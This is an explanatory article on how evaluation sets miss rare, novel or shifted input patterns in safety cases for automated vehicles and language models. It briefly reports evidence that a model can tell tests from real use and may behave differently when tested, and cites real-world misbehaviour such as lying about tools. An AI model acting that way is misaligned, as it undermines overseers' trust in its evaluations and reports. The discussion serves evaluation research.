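# Novel and unrepresented inputs as a residual risk in machine-learning safety cases

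## What the risk is and the terms used to discuss it

Developers test a machine-learning system on a finite set of inputs before releasing it. In use, the system receives kinds of input that were not in that set, including some that nobody had thought of, and it may respond to them harmfully. Safety engineers treat this possibility as a *residual risk*, which is a risk that remains after all planned safety measures and that somebody has to accept explicitly. It arises both for automated vehicles in road traffic and for deployed language models responding to user requests.

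The running example is a hypothetical self-driving delivery vehicle that regularly meets road works in a city. Its operator requires that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these encounters result in a harmful failure, such as hitting a worker or driving into a trench. The operator has logs of 20,000 encounters from earlier operation and records of 3,000 encounters that the current software version completed without a harmful failure. The older logs show what kinds of road works exist, but the operator can use only the 3,000 newer encounters to judge how the current version handles them.

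### How a test result enters a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. (The wider term *assurance case* also covers properties other than safety.) This wording follows a definition in UK Defence Standard 00-56 that *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes as highly cited. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil and rail industries followed after disasters of their own. Industries have mostly adopted safety cases because they look sensible, and critics complain, as the paper acknowledges, that there is little robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation.

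A safety case consists of claims about what is true of the system, evidence that supports the lowest-level claims, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. For the delivery vehicle, the top claim is that harmful failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with road works, on the streets and in the weather that the design covers. An argument splits this into smaller claims: the sensors detect the closure, the planning software finds a safe path around it, and the vehicle stops when no such path exists. Test reports, simulations and driving records provide the evidence for each smaller claim.

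Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through a chain of this kind for a camera system that detects stop signs. They start with the need to stop at junctions and derive a requirement that the detector find a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. They use that and two companion requirements to derive a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure for object detectors. The detector has to keep that score across a table of conditions: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and signs that are partly hidden or damaged. The test result is at the bottom of the chain, as evidence that the score holds. The table does not include falling snow, so a detector could pass every test in the chain without its developers learning anything about how it performs in snowfall. Paterson and colleagues offer the table as an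 illustration and add that it would need its own justification.

The step from test result to claim has a mathematical form, which Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, sets out. Let P(i) be the probability of meeting input i in operation. Let A(i) mean that the input satisfies the assumptions on which the safety case rests, and G(i) that the system's response to it meets the safety guarantee. The system is acceptably safe when

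(sum of P(i) over inputs where A and G hold) ÷ (sum of P(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion, 0.9999 for the delivery vehicle. Nobody can know P exactly for something as open-ended as city traffic, so testers use a proxy. They divide the number of failures by the number of tests and check whether one minus that rate exceeds AC. The proxy treats all inputs as equally likely, as Burton points out, and so testers ought to choose inputs that reflect what the system will really meet.

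A pattern absent from the tests has zero weight in the proxy, however often it occurs on the road, so an inference from the failure count can be wrong even if the count is accurate.

The delivery vehicle's 3,000 clean encounters are also too few to show that it meets the limit, a weakness that is easy to confuse with the weight-zero problem. If every encounter carried the same independent risk, a vehicle with three times the permitted risk would still have about a 40% chance of producing that clean record. More driving fixes this, but it does much less for the weight-zero problem if it keeps to the same streets and hours.

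### Domains, demands and patterns

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions that the designers intend the system to handle safely. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) includes place, time and environment among these conditions, as well as vehicle properties such as speed and sensing range. The *target operational domain* (TOD) is the set of real conditions the system may meet, and it can be wider. If the delivery vehicle's ODD excludes snow and snow starts to fall halfway through its round, the snowy encounter violates A in Burton's formula and drops out of both sums. The vehicle can then satisfy the criterion while operating in conditions it was not designed to handle safely, so Burton calls for a separate argument that the assumptions stay true in operation.

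A *demand* is one occasion on which the system must respond correctly, such as one encounter with road works or one user request. An *input pattern* is a category of inputs that matters for safety, such as "lane closed by cones at night". Analysts have to judge how finely to divide these categories, and their choice affects how many examples each pattern has. The 20,000 logged encounters may look complete if all cone closures are grouped together, but many become the only example of their pattern if closures are separated by lighting, weather, road layout and type of cone.

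The *evaluation set* is the finite collection of inputs or scenarios on which developers test the system before release. An *unrepresented pattern* is one that can occur in operation but is absent from that set. A *novel pattern* is an unrepresented pattern that nobody had identified when the safety case was written. The *unseen mass*, U, is the share of future demands that will fall into categories not yet observed, so one missing pattern that occurs every week may matter more than a thousand that rarely occur.

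### The four areas of ISO 21448

Most of the vocabulary for this risk on the roads comes from ISO 21448, a standard on the *safety of the intended functionality*. It concerns harm that occurs when nothing in the vehicle has broken, but what the engineers specified or built is inadequate for the situation. One of ISO's examples is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process properly because the specification omits it.

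The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, numbered below as in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025). The road-works examples are hypothetical.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: cones close one lane in daylight, and the vehicle passes safely | Area 2: a fallen cone lies in the open lane, and engineers know that the detector often misses it |
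| **Unknown** | Area 4: a layout nobody has listed, which the vehicle would handle | Area 3: a layout nobody has listed, which the vehicle would mishandle |

"Known" here means known to the people doing the analysis. A pattern in the training data is still unknown in this sense if no engineer has noticed it. ISO prescribes work to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. Once someone discovers an Area 3 scenario, it moves to Area 2, and engineers can change the vehicle or restrict where it drives.

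The risk from novel patterns lies in Area 3, which contains the unlisted scenarios that are harmful. Nobody can distinguish these from the harmless unlisted scenarios in Area 4 before they occur.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, calls for developers to set an acceptance criterion for residual risk and to evaluate the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios separately from that from known ones. The 2022 edition is current, and a second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

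ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this approach to AI components. It calls for an assurance argument specific to each project because ISO considers AI applications too varied and too quick to change for detailed general requirements. In February 2026, ISO marked the document for revision. It has also registered a multi-part 8800 series.

UL 4600, a standard from the American standards body UL, calls for a safety argument covering the whole life cycle of a vehicle that drives without human supervision. Such a vehicle has no driver to catch problems the tests missed. The latest edition is the third, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023).

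Paterson and colleagues call their method Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Developers who follow it describe the operating environment, derive requirements for the component and its data from that description, and argue in six stages that the evidence is sufficient. Paterson and colleagues concede that nobody can supply a complete set of possible inputs in an open world.

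None of the four has a chat assistant as its main subject, and Paterson and colleagues state that they mainly have conventional components in mind, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. Habli and colleagues observe that work on safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models mostly examines whether a model has dangerous capabilities, in isolation from any specific deployment. This limits its use here, because without a stated environment there is no ODD against which to check an evaluation set for gaps.

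### Splitting the risk in two

Every demand falls either into a category already observed or into one not yet observed. The overall probability of harm is therefore a weighted average:

harm per demand = (1 − U) × harm rate on seen patterns + U × harm rate on unseen patterns

As an invented example, suppose that U is 1% and that the delivery vehicle fails harmfully in 1 in 20,000 encounters of the seen kinds. The first term then uses about half of the allowance of 1 in 10,000, so the vehicle may fail in at most about 1 in 200 encounters of the unseen kinds. If U is 0.1%, that limit rises to about 1 in 20. U must fall to about 1 in 20,000 before the vehicle could fail in every encounter of the unseen kinds and still meet the target.

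Tests on seen patterns can measure the harm rate on those patterns, but they give no information about the last factor, the harm rate on unseen patterns. For example, two vehicles might behave identically in every kind of road works observed so far, but one stops whenever the scene looks odd and the other carries on at speed. Their harm rates on unseen patterns could be close to 0 and close to 1 respectively, and no amount of further testing on the familiar kinds of road works would reveal the difference.

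Machine-learning models are meant to generalise, and developers routinely test them on inputs withheld from training. But a withheld photograph of cones at night is a new input from a familiar pattern, so a good score on it belongs in the first term. Success across many different patterns gives some reason to hope for success on the next one, provided that the unseen patterns are about as easy as the seen ones. This assumption is doubtful, since patterns often stay unseen because they are rare, in which case the training data probably lack them too. Paterson and colleagues remark that the samples of most interest for safety are often harder to obtain.

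### Four situations that look alike

People use phrases such as "edge case" for several different problems, which affect the formula in different ways.

Sometimes nobody on the project has imagined a pattern, such as a lane closure that a contractor marks with a projected line of light. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, call this *ontological* uncertainty, the "unknown unknown". They illustrate it with astronomers who believe that their universe holds two planets until a third makes the orbits deviate from their predictions. Better measurements of the two known planets would not have helped, because the third was missing from the model. Gansch and Adee argue that developers of vehicles for open environments can never dismiss this kind of uncertainty, and that the safety case should show how they addressed it. Such patterns contribute to U, and nobody can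 write a test for them in advance.

A pattern that the engineers know about but have not tested is a much easier problem. They may know that road crews use hand-held stop boards, or that some users write to a chat assistant in Welsh, but have no such cases in the evaluation set. Gansch and Adee call gaps in knowledge that people are aware of *epistemic* uncertainty, or "known unknowns". The engineers can soon write the missing test. Until then, if stop boards appear in the logs, they count as a seen pattern that the measured harm rate leaves out; otherwise, they belong to U.

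*Distribution shift* can occur without the vehicle meeting anything new. Suppose the vehicle fails harmfully in 1 in 5,000 night closures and 1 in 50,000 other road works. The city then starts laying cable after dark, which raises night closures from 2% of encounters to 20%. The average harm rate on seen patterns more than doubles, from about 1 in 42,000 to about 1 in 18,000, although the software and U have not changed. Once somebody notices the change, they can correct the estimate by reweighting the existing results by the new frequencies.

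Adversaries break the formula in a different way. An attacker might design a sticker that makes a detector misread a sign, or write a prompt to get around a chat assistant's safeguards. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse by ordinary users but excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO refers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. This separation makes statistical sense because road crews do not choose their layouts to defeat the vehicle, so past frequencies are some guide to future ones. Attackers, however, search for inputs that make the system fail and repeat whichever one works. An input with no history can therefore become common within days, and U has no stable value to estimate.

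## Why evaluation sets miss input patterns

The plainest reason why an evaluation set lacks a pattern is that the set is finite and the pattern is rare. If a pattern makes up a fraction p of operation and testers draw n encounters independently, the probability that none of them shows the pattern is

(1 − p)^n

For small p this is close to e^(−np). A road-works layout that the delivery vehicle meets once in 10,000 encounters would use up the operator's entire allowance if the vehicle failed harmfully every time. Yet the layout would have a 74% chance of being absent from the 3,000 encounters of the current software version, and a 14% chance of being absent from the 20,000 older logs.

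*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to harmful answers from language models. A model that answers harmfully once in 100,000 prompts on average has a 90.5% chance of giving no harmful answers in a test of 10,000 prompts, and a 37% chance in a test of 100,000.

A reviewer can estimate which input patterns a random evaluation set is likely to miss. A pattern that occurs in a fraction p of encounters has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3/p random encounters, so a set of 3,000 reliably includes only patterns with a frequency of about 1 in 1,000 or more. If the safety case relies on the vehicle handling rarer patterns, the testers need to have searched for them deliberately.

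### Heavy tails

One missing layout might not matter much, but many rare patterns can together make up a significant share of operation. Engineers say that such a distribution has a *heavy tail*. Suppose there are 1,000 patterns, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. Together they make up 1% of operation. A set of 10,000 random draws will miss about 905 of them, so roughly 0.9% of future encounters will belong to untested patterns. A set of 100,000 draws will still miss about 368.

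Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) that fixing the surprises found in testing may barely improve a self-driving car's safety if they come in many rare kinds. He imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its developers drive it for a billion miles, meet about 1,000 surprises, and fix whatever they find. If the surprises come in 100 equally common kinds, the developers see each kind about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, they see only about 1% of them, and the fixed car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles. To reduce the rate to one surprise per 100 million miles, they would have to find 99% of the kinds, which would take about 460 billion miles of driving.

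Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, apply this to the workflow of ISO 21448. They warn that with a heavy tail, developers may lack the resources to discover enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

The argument fails under several conditions:

- The surprises come in few kinds, as in the first version of the example. Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and on the slide that shows the distribution there is a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".
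- One fix deals with many kinds at once. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a blog post that sets out the argument briefly, concedes that it will help to generalise from road data to whole classes of unusual situations.
- The target is lenient enough for the untested remainder to fit within it. A commenter on *What’s Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point: the required threshold varies by domain, and testing can still reach it in some of them.
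- The vehicle notices that something is odd and stops safely, in which case it can avoid harm without having met the pattern before.
- Testers can aim at the dangerous cases. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes how random testing can spend almost its whole budget on safe cases. DNV's example is a car following another, where the danger depends on distance and speed. Aiming is much harder when nobody can say which variables matter.

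Koopman's example also assumes, in the developers' favour, that every fix works. He doubts this in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, written after a run of robotaxi recalls. He cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. The heavy-tail argument implies that a long list of fixes is weak evidence of progress, though it does not prove that fixing one case at a time will fail.

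If a reviewer finds that most failures logged late in a test campaign are still of new kinds, the tail is probably heavy. In both versions of Koopman's example, the developers log about 1,000 surprises. Nine in ten are repeats when there are 100 kinds of surprise, but almost none are when there are 100,000.

### Combinations of ordinary things

An evaluation set can include every feature of a scene but not their combination. Suppose that rain and a cyclist alongside each occur in 1 in 10 of the delivery vehicle's encounters, and that temporary traffic lights and a parked lorry hiding the signs each occur in 1 in 20. If these factors are independent, the set of 3,000 encounters will on average contain each factor at least 150 times, each pair between about 7 and 30 times, and each group of three about once. All four occur together in 1 in 40,000 encounters, so the set has a 93% chance of containing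 no example.

The number of combinations grows very quickly. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* considers a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a problem, and arrives at 100^6, or a trillion, places where problems can occur. That figure counts each group of six many times, in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups, which is still too many to test one by one.

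Most combinations are harmless, but the worrying ones change what the vehicle should do. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the vehicle should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may well lack one or both of these scenes.

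A coverage table that counts each factor separately, such as encounters in rain and encounters with cyclists, is a sign that the evaluation set may miss combinations of factors. A reviewer should ask for the joint counts, starting with combinations that reverse the correct response.

### Collection, filtering and labelling

The absence formula assumes that testers sample inputs from real operation. If they sample from a narrower source, a pattern can be missing from it entirely, and collecting more data from that source will never reveal it. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it on rain or construction zones. An evaluation set from the same fair-weather drives would have had the same gap, so the system could have scored well on it.

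Filtering can remove input patterns from an evaluation set even when the original source is broad. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to predict how new models would behave after release. They used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations from employees and enterprise accounts, traffic from the developer interface and the coding tool Codex, and every conversation with an attached file. These exclusions are understandable, and Williams and colleagues state that their estimates best represent the remaining conversations. But even a much larger sample filtered this way would contain no conversations in which a user uploads a doctor's letter and asks about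 a dose.

Filtering a test set can remove inputs that the test is meant to cover. Kaur describes a Chinese subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Its makers dropped questions with highly sensitive keywords to get past the content filters of commercial models. They then cut the rest to 300 questions in each of seven categories, regardless of how common each category is in real use.

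Labels can hide a pattern that is present in the data. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* discusses a language model that filters out false alarms from a scanner for leaked passwords and keys. A developer may dismiss an alert because it was false, but also because they have replaced the leaked key, accepted the risk, or needed to get on with their work. If evaluators count every dismissal as a false alarm, they label real leaks as harmless and score the model as correct when it suppresses them.

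To find these gaps, a reviewer needs to know how many items each step removed and why. A set with no ambiguous, unreadable or disputed items is suspicious, because such items are common in real operation.

### Benchmark prompts and real requests

Language-model benchmarks often have this problem on a large scale, since their makers may write the questions without sampling what users ask. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared about 6,000 climate questions that people had asked language models with about 3,000 from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models had generated from textbooks. They used another language model to sort both sets by topic and purpose. As much as 60% of the benchmark questions asked for a fact, roughly 40 percentage points more than among the user questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing.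 They also asked about climate policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark barely covers. The difference in purpose persisted when Liu and colleagues looked only at atmospheric science, the benchmark's main topic, so the choice of topics does not explain it. The study covers only one benchmark on one subject.

Evaluation sets also differ from real inputs in wording. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes prominent benchmarks as highly formal, like standardised tests or technical documentation, whereas people write to models informally and leave things out.

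Kaur compared two safety benchmarks made up of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public chat dataset. The benchmark prompts had a text similarity score of about 0.18 against each other and under 0.06 against the real queries. This comparison needs some care because ordinary requests are so varied that they may have little in common even with one another, and because the benchmarks were meant to imitate attackers, not typical users. Kaur accepts that the result doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

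Williams and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5.2 to distinguish complete records of tests from those of real conversations. It classified 98.9–100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. The tests therefore had recognisable features that real traffic mostly lacks, and a model that can recognise a test may also behave differently in one.

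A clean benchmark result therefore puts no limit on the harm rate in use unless someone can justify a link between the two. Kaur points out that all the failures could occur on requests that are common in use but almost absent from the benchmark. A reviewer can shuffle benchmark items with real requests and ask a colleague to separate them. If the colleague can do so easily, the benchmark is missing something, although finding out what may take more work.

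### Catalogues of what experts thought of

Many evaluation sets start from a list of conditions that experts consider important, and testers then collect or simulate examples of each. A condition the experts forgot has no tag, so testers don't count its examples or notice when the set contains none.

Adee, Gansch and colleagues developed a way to look for omitted conditions in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2021). Two experts first listed conditions that might make a lidar system (which senses objects with laser light) miss an object, such as another object partly hiding it. Adee and colleagues turned the list into a network of probabilities and fitted it to training data. They then searched separate test data for scenes with more improbable results than the network predicted. After examining these scenes, the experts could either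 attribute them to chance or propose a new condition, such as dense traffic. They could keep the new condition if adding it reduced the number of unexplained scenes.

Adee and colleagues worked with about 20,000 labelled instances, mostly from European motorways. One scene they illustrate shows cars loaded on a trailer, the sort of thing people recognise at once but still leave off a list. The method is useful because it starts from the system's errors rather than from what somebody imagined. However, it cannot find a condition that the recording vehicle never encountered, and motorway data will contain few of the city road works that matter for the delivery vehicle.

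Evaluations of language models can also miss failures that appear in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned before restoring limited access.

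A reviewer should suspect that the catalogue is incomplete if it has not grown since the first workshop despite months of operation, or if failures cluster in scenes where none of the listed conditions was present.

### Near-duplicates

An evaluation set can contain far fewer independent samples than items. Suppose the delivery vehicle's 3,000 encounters came from only 120 sites, with 25 encounters at each. A layout that exists at 1 site in 100 then has a 30% chance of being absent from the set. Using n = 3,000 in the absence formula, instead of n = 120, would wrongly put that chance at practically zero.

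Statisticians correct for such clusters with an *effective sample size*:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the average number of items in a cluster and ρ measures how strongly results within a cluster agree, from 0 (no more than results from different clusters) to 1 (completely). Kaur works out that clusters of 25 with a ρ of only 0.1 leave about 29% of the nominal size, so 3,000 encounters would count as about 880. If ρ is 1, they count as 120. The appropriate value depends on the question. Whether the vehicle fails may vary between passes with traffic and light, but the layout of a site stays much the same, so for missing layouts the number of sites is what counts.

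Kaur assumes the values of ρ rather than measuring them, but also discusses a published case. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a language model from 2023, reports a test on 328 harmful prompts. On four of them, the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the resulting 1,640 responses still cover at most 328 different requests. Responses to the same prompt were also not independent, since about half of those sampled for one of the four prompts went wrong. Because the card counts prompts rather than responses, readers cannot work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

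A large item count reported without the number of sources, such as sites, drives, patients or prompt templates, is a sign that the set may be repetitive. Reviewers can also keep one item from each source and recalculate the results. If the conclusions no longer hold, the set seemed strong only because it included many items from the same sources.

### Change over time and adaptation

Even a perfectly representative evaluation set becomes outdated as inputs change. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, to train small language models on prompts from one period, user group or place and test them on prompts from another. For each test, they also trained a second model on prompts from the new setting, and a judge model compared the two models' answers.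 Across 192 such settings, the judge preferred the second model's answers in 73% of comparisons on average, and in 88% when the prompts came from a different user group. Prompts also differed far more between places than between periods, so a service that opens in a new country may need a new evaluation set sooner than one that has only run for another year.

Other results suggest that age alone is less of a problem. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict how often recent OpenAI models would misbehave in real use. Their predictions for three of these models were within a factor of about three on average. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six types of misbehaviour most closely connected with using tools and carrying out tasks, such as lying about tools. The range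 of things people do with a model had changed more than ordinary chat had. People rarely used chatbots for tool-based tasks in 2023, and the old conversations contain few examples.

Sometimes deploying a system changes the inputs it receives. Pedestrians who learn that a driverless delivery vehicle always gives way may start stepping out in front of it, and a road crew may wave it through gaps that they would never offer a human driver. Users of a language model that handles short tasks well will give it longer ones. Collecting more data before release would not capture these patterns, because they did not exist yet.

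A reviewer should compare when and where the data were collected with when and where the system will be used, and ask what has changed. If all the data were collected before the public first encountered the system, the evaluation set can't show how people adapt their behavior to it.

### Averages that hide a failing group

Even when a pattern is well represented in the evaluation set, a single overall score can hide poor performance on it. In the earlier example, the delivery vehicle failed at twice the permitted rate during night closures, but these closures were so rare at first that its overall failure rate looked comfortably safe.

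In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups in medical imaging. They trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts in a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 of them. Its overall accuracy was 0.87. When they divided the images by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and camera position, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When an algorithm grouped the images by their visual features and the model's predictions, accuracy in the 15 resulting groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.92.

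The group at 0.61 is less alarming than it looks, because the algorithm formed it partly from images that the model had classified as positive, so it was bound to accumulate false alarms. The same caution applies to the groups in which the model missed many enlarged hearts, but one of them, made up largely of patients with support devices such as tubes, still deserves attention. The model detected only 15% of the enlarged hearts in this group, against 47% overall. Its accuracy there was still 0.91, above average, because most of the patients did not have an enlarged heart. A reviewer who compared groups only by accuracy would have judged this one of the better ones. Bissoto and colleagues could not fully explain several of the groups, even with more than 80 recorded attributes.

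*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) found a similar effect in hospital prediction models, which did markedly worse on patients unlike those in the development data. The single figure usually reported for a new hospital averaged over all patients and so concealed the difference. Extra data can make this average more misleading. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found that, at one hospital, adding intensive-care records from any other hospital raised overall accuracy but worsened outcomes for patients whose race was recorded as "Other".

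Averages can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. Marzyeh Ghassemi's group at MIT found that the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6–75% of the data in a new setting (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*).

The warning sign is a report that gives a single score, or breaks the score down only by whatever labels were available. A reviewer should ask for the worst group's result on each type of error and the number of cases in that group, since a group of 20 can score very badly or perfectly by chance.

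## Checking an evaluation set against real operation

Developers can find many of these gaps before release if they have records of real operation to compare with the evaluation set. The comparison has six steps:

1. State the ODD, which fixes the conditions that the evaluation set has to include.
2. Choose the factors that could change how the system behaves or what it ought to do, such as weather and lighting.
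3. Divide each factor into levels, such as "dry" and "rain".
4. Estimate from operational records how often each combination of levels occurs.
5. Count the same combinations in the evaluation set and compare.
6. Fill the gaps with new tests or declare them, either by narrowing the ODD or by listing the missing combinations in the safety case.

Suppose the operator of the delivery vehicle adds night (2% of encounters) to the four conditions from the earlier example: rain and a cyclist alongside (10% each), and temporary traffic lights and a lorry hiding the signs (5% each). Each condition is either present or absent, which makes 32 combinations. If the conditions are independent, 14 of these combinations will each occur less than once, on average, in the 3,000 encounters of the current software version. Together, the 14 make up only about 0.1% of operation, but that is ten times the operator's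 whole allowance for harmful failures. The 20,000 older logs should contain about 21 such encounters, which engineers could use as models for staged tests.

Factors in real operation are rarely independent (fewer people cycle in the rain), so the operator should count combinations in the logs instead of multiplying the percentages for each factor. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that developers can work out how often a scenario occurs if they extract it from a continuous stream of driving data. They can't work this out from clips that engineers saved because they looked interesting. One company's logs may be too small for rare combinations. European research projects are linking scenario databases so that a developer can search several at once.

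The same steps work for a chat assistant, with factors such as language, topic, purpose and whether the user attaches a file. Liu and colleagues did this kind of check when they compared climate questions with a benchmark, using topic and purpose as the factors.

### Data requirements in AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

Paterson and colleagues define the four AMLAS criteria for data. *Relevance* means that the data match the operating environment and the system's own sensors. *Accuracy* concerns errors in collecting, processing and labelling. *Balance* means that each class has enough samples, and *completeness* means that the samples include all the features of concern that developers have identified.

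For the stop-sign detector, the completeness requirement is to have samples of every viable combination in the table of conditions. The table has six factors with three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. In the example, the developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. They also find too few warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so they merge those signs into a single class. This balances the counts, but the sign for one species could now be missing altogether without affecting them. A reviewer should therefore ask which levels the developers merged, and why.

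ISO/PAS 8800 has a longer list of properties, including representativeness, completeness, independence and traceability. It also sets out a life cycle for datasets, from requirements to maintenance. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), each safety requirement has to link to the dataset requirements that follow from it, and each dataset requirement has to link back to a safety requirement.

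Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe how a team might do this. Analysts can go through a planned dataset with guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong", and notice, for example, that it has no pedestrians at night. The test set is not independent of the training set if developers put neighbouring frames of one video into both. But one of the requirements they work through is only that a dataset contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated, so 10,000 annotated pictures of an empty motorway in sunshine would meet it. A minimum count helps with this check only if it applies to each pattern separately.

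An evaluation set is *representative* if patterns occur in it in the same proportions as in operation, and *complete* if nothing important is missing. The two conflict in a set of modest size. The delivery vehicle's 3,000 encounters could have nearly perfect proportions and still lack most of the 14 rare combinations. If the operator adds ten staged examples of each, all 14 will be present, but they will make up about 4.5% of the set instead of 0.1%, so its raw failure rate will no longer estimate the rate on the road.

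Test engineers often want an evaluation set to differ from real operation. Paterson and colleagues accept that verification data does not need to be balanced or complete, and they expect it to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble. The simplest arrangement is to keep a random part of the set for estimating the failure rate and a separate part for finding faults, and never to pool the two.

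### Measuring representativeness

Step 5 needs a measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are, but step 4 supplies only an estimate of one set. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues at the University of Warwick (2025) propose a method that accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate. The method considers only conditions that lie in both the TOD and the ODD. Its worked example has five factors with two levels each: weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. These factors combine into 32 categories but are not independent, since weather and speed depend on road type, and traffic depends on time of day.

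To estimate how common each category is in operation, the Warwick group uses a *Dirichlet model*, a standard way of describing uncertainty about proportions that add up to one. The analyst starts with a guess y for the category's share and a strength s, which says how many imaginary observations the guess is worth. After n real observations, c of them in the category, the expected share is

(s × y + c) ÷ (s + n)

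The guess has little effect when a category has plenty of observations, but if a listed category never occurs in the data, its estimate comes entirely from the guess. For a category absent from the delivery vehicle's 20,000 logs, a guess of 1 in 32 gives an estimate of about 8 in a million at strength 5 and 31 in a million at strength 20. The Warwick group therefore calculates with a range of strengths and reports an interval.

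The measure itself is the *total variation distance*:

D = ½ × (sum over categories of |share in evaluation set − share in operation|)

D is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the two sets have no category in common. It also equals the largest difference between the two sets' proportions for any group of categories, so the gap of roughly 40 percentage points that Liu and colleagues found for factual questions means D is at least about 0.4.

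For their example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues generated 1,600 synthetic scenarios and deliberately oversampled the difficult ones, for instance by giving adverse weather 1.4 times its normal weight and urban roads 1.3 times. With prior strengths from 5 to 20, they report a D between 0.00114 and 0.00452 and conclude that the overall mismatch is below 0.5%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a second measure, was at most 0.00004.

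These distances look too small. If the 32 categories were equally common, a random sample of 1,600 encounters from operation would on average be about 0.055 from the true proportions by chance alone. A suite that deliberately oversamples bad weather should not be more than ten times closer. The example probably has no separate sample of operation. The reported distances grow almost exactly in proportion to s ÷ (s + 1,600), which is what the formula produces if the suite's own 1,600 scenarios also serve as the observations of operation. The calculation would then compare the suite mostly with itself. Comparing the suite directly with the assumed operational frequencies, using the probabilities and weights listed in the paper, gives a D of about 0.11.

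The interval also reflects only uncertainty about the strength of the prior and leaves out sampling error. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation suites and operational estimates often come from the same limited data, which can hide biases they share, and plan to work on this. The method is still usable, but a developer who adopts it should take the operational counts from an independent source and widen the interval to account for sampling error.

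### Coverage metrics

A distance between proportions is unsuitable for checking completeness because a missing rare category barely changes it. Coverage metrics instead measure whether there are enough examples of each category. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, distinguish two kinds. *Type I coverage* is the extent to which the collected scenarios include all relevant aspects of the ODD, and *Type II coverage* is the extent to which they account for everything in the driving data they came from.

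For Type I, analysts sort scenarios into categories such as "cut-in" and attach tags such as "truck". They then count the examples of every pairing of tag and category, up to a required number n:

Type I coverage = (sum over pairings of the smaller of n and the count) ÷ (n × number of pairings)

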